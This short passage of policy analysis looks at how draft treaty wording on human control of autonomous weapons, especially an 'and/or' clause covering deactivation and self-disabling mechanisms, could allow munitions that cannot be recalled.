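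Over the next two years, governments could agree on a detailed text about human control and still disagree about whether it binds them. They could also get a binding protocol by accepting weaker wording. For example, a protocol that kept the December draft's "and/or" would legally require members to provide a way to deactivate each autonomous weapon, a mechanism that disables it, or both. Because either one would be enough, members could still activate a munition that nobody could call back during the hour it spends over the radars.
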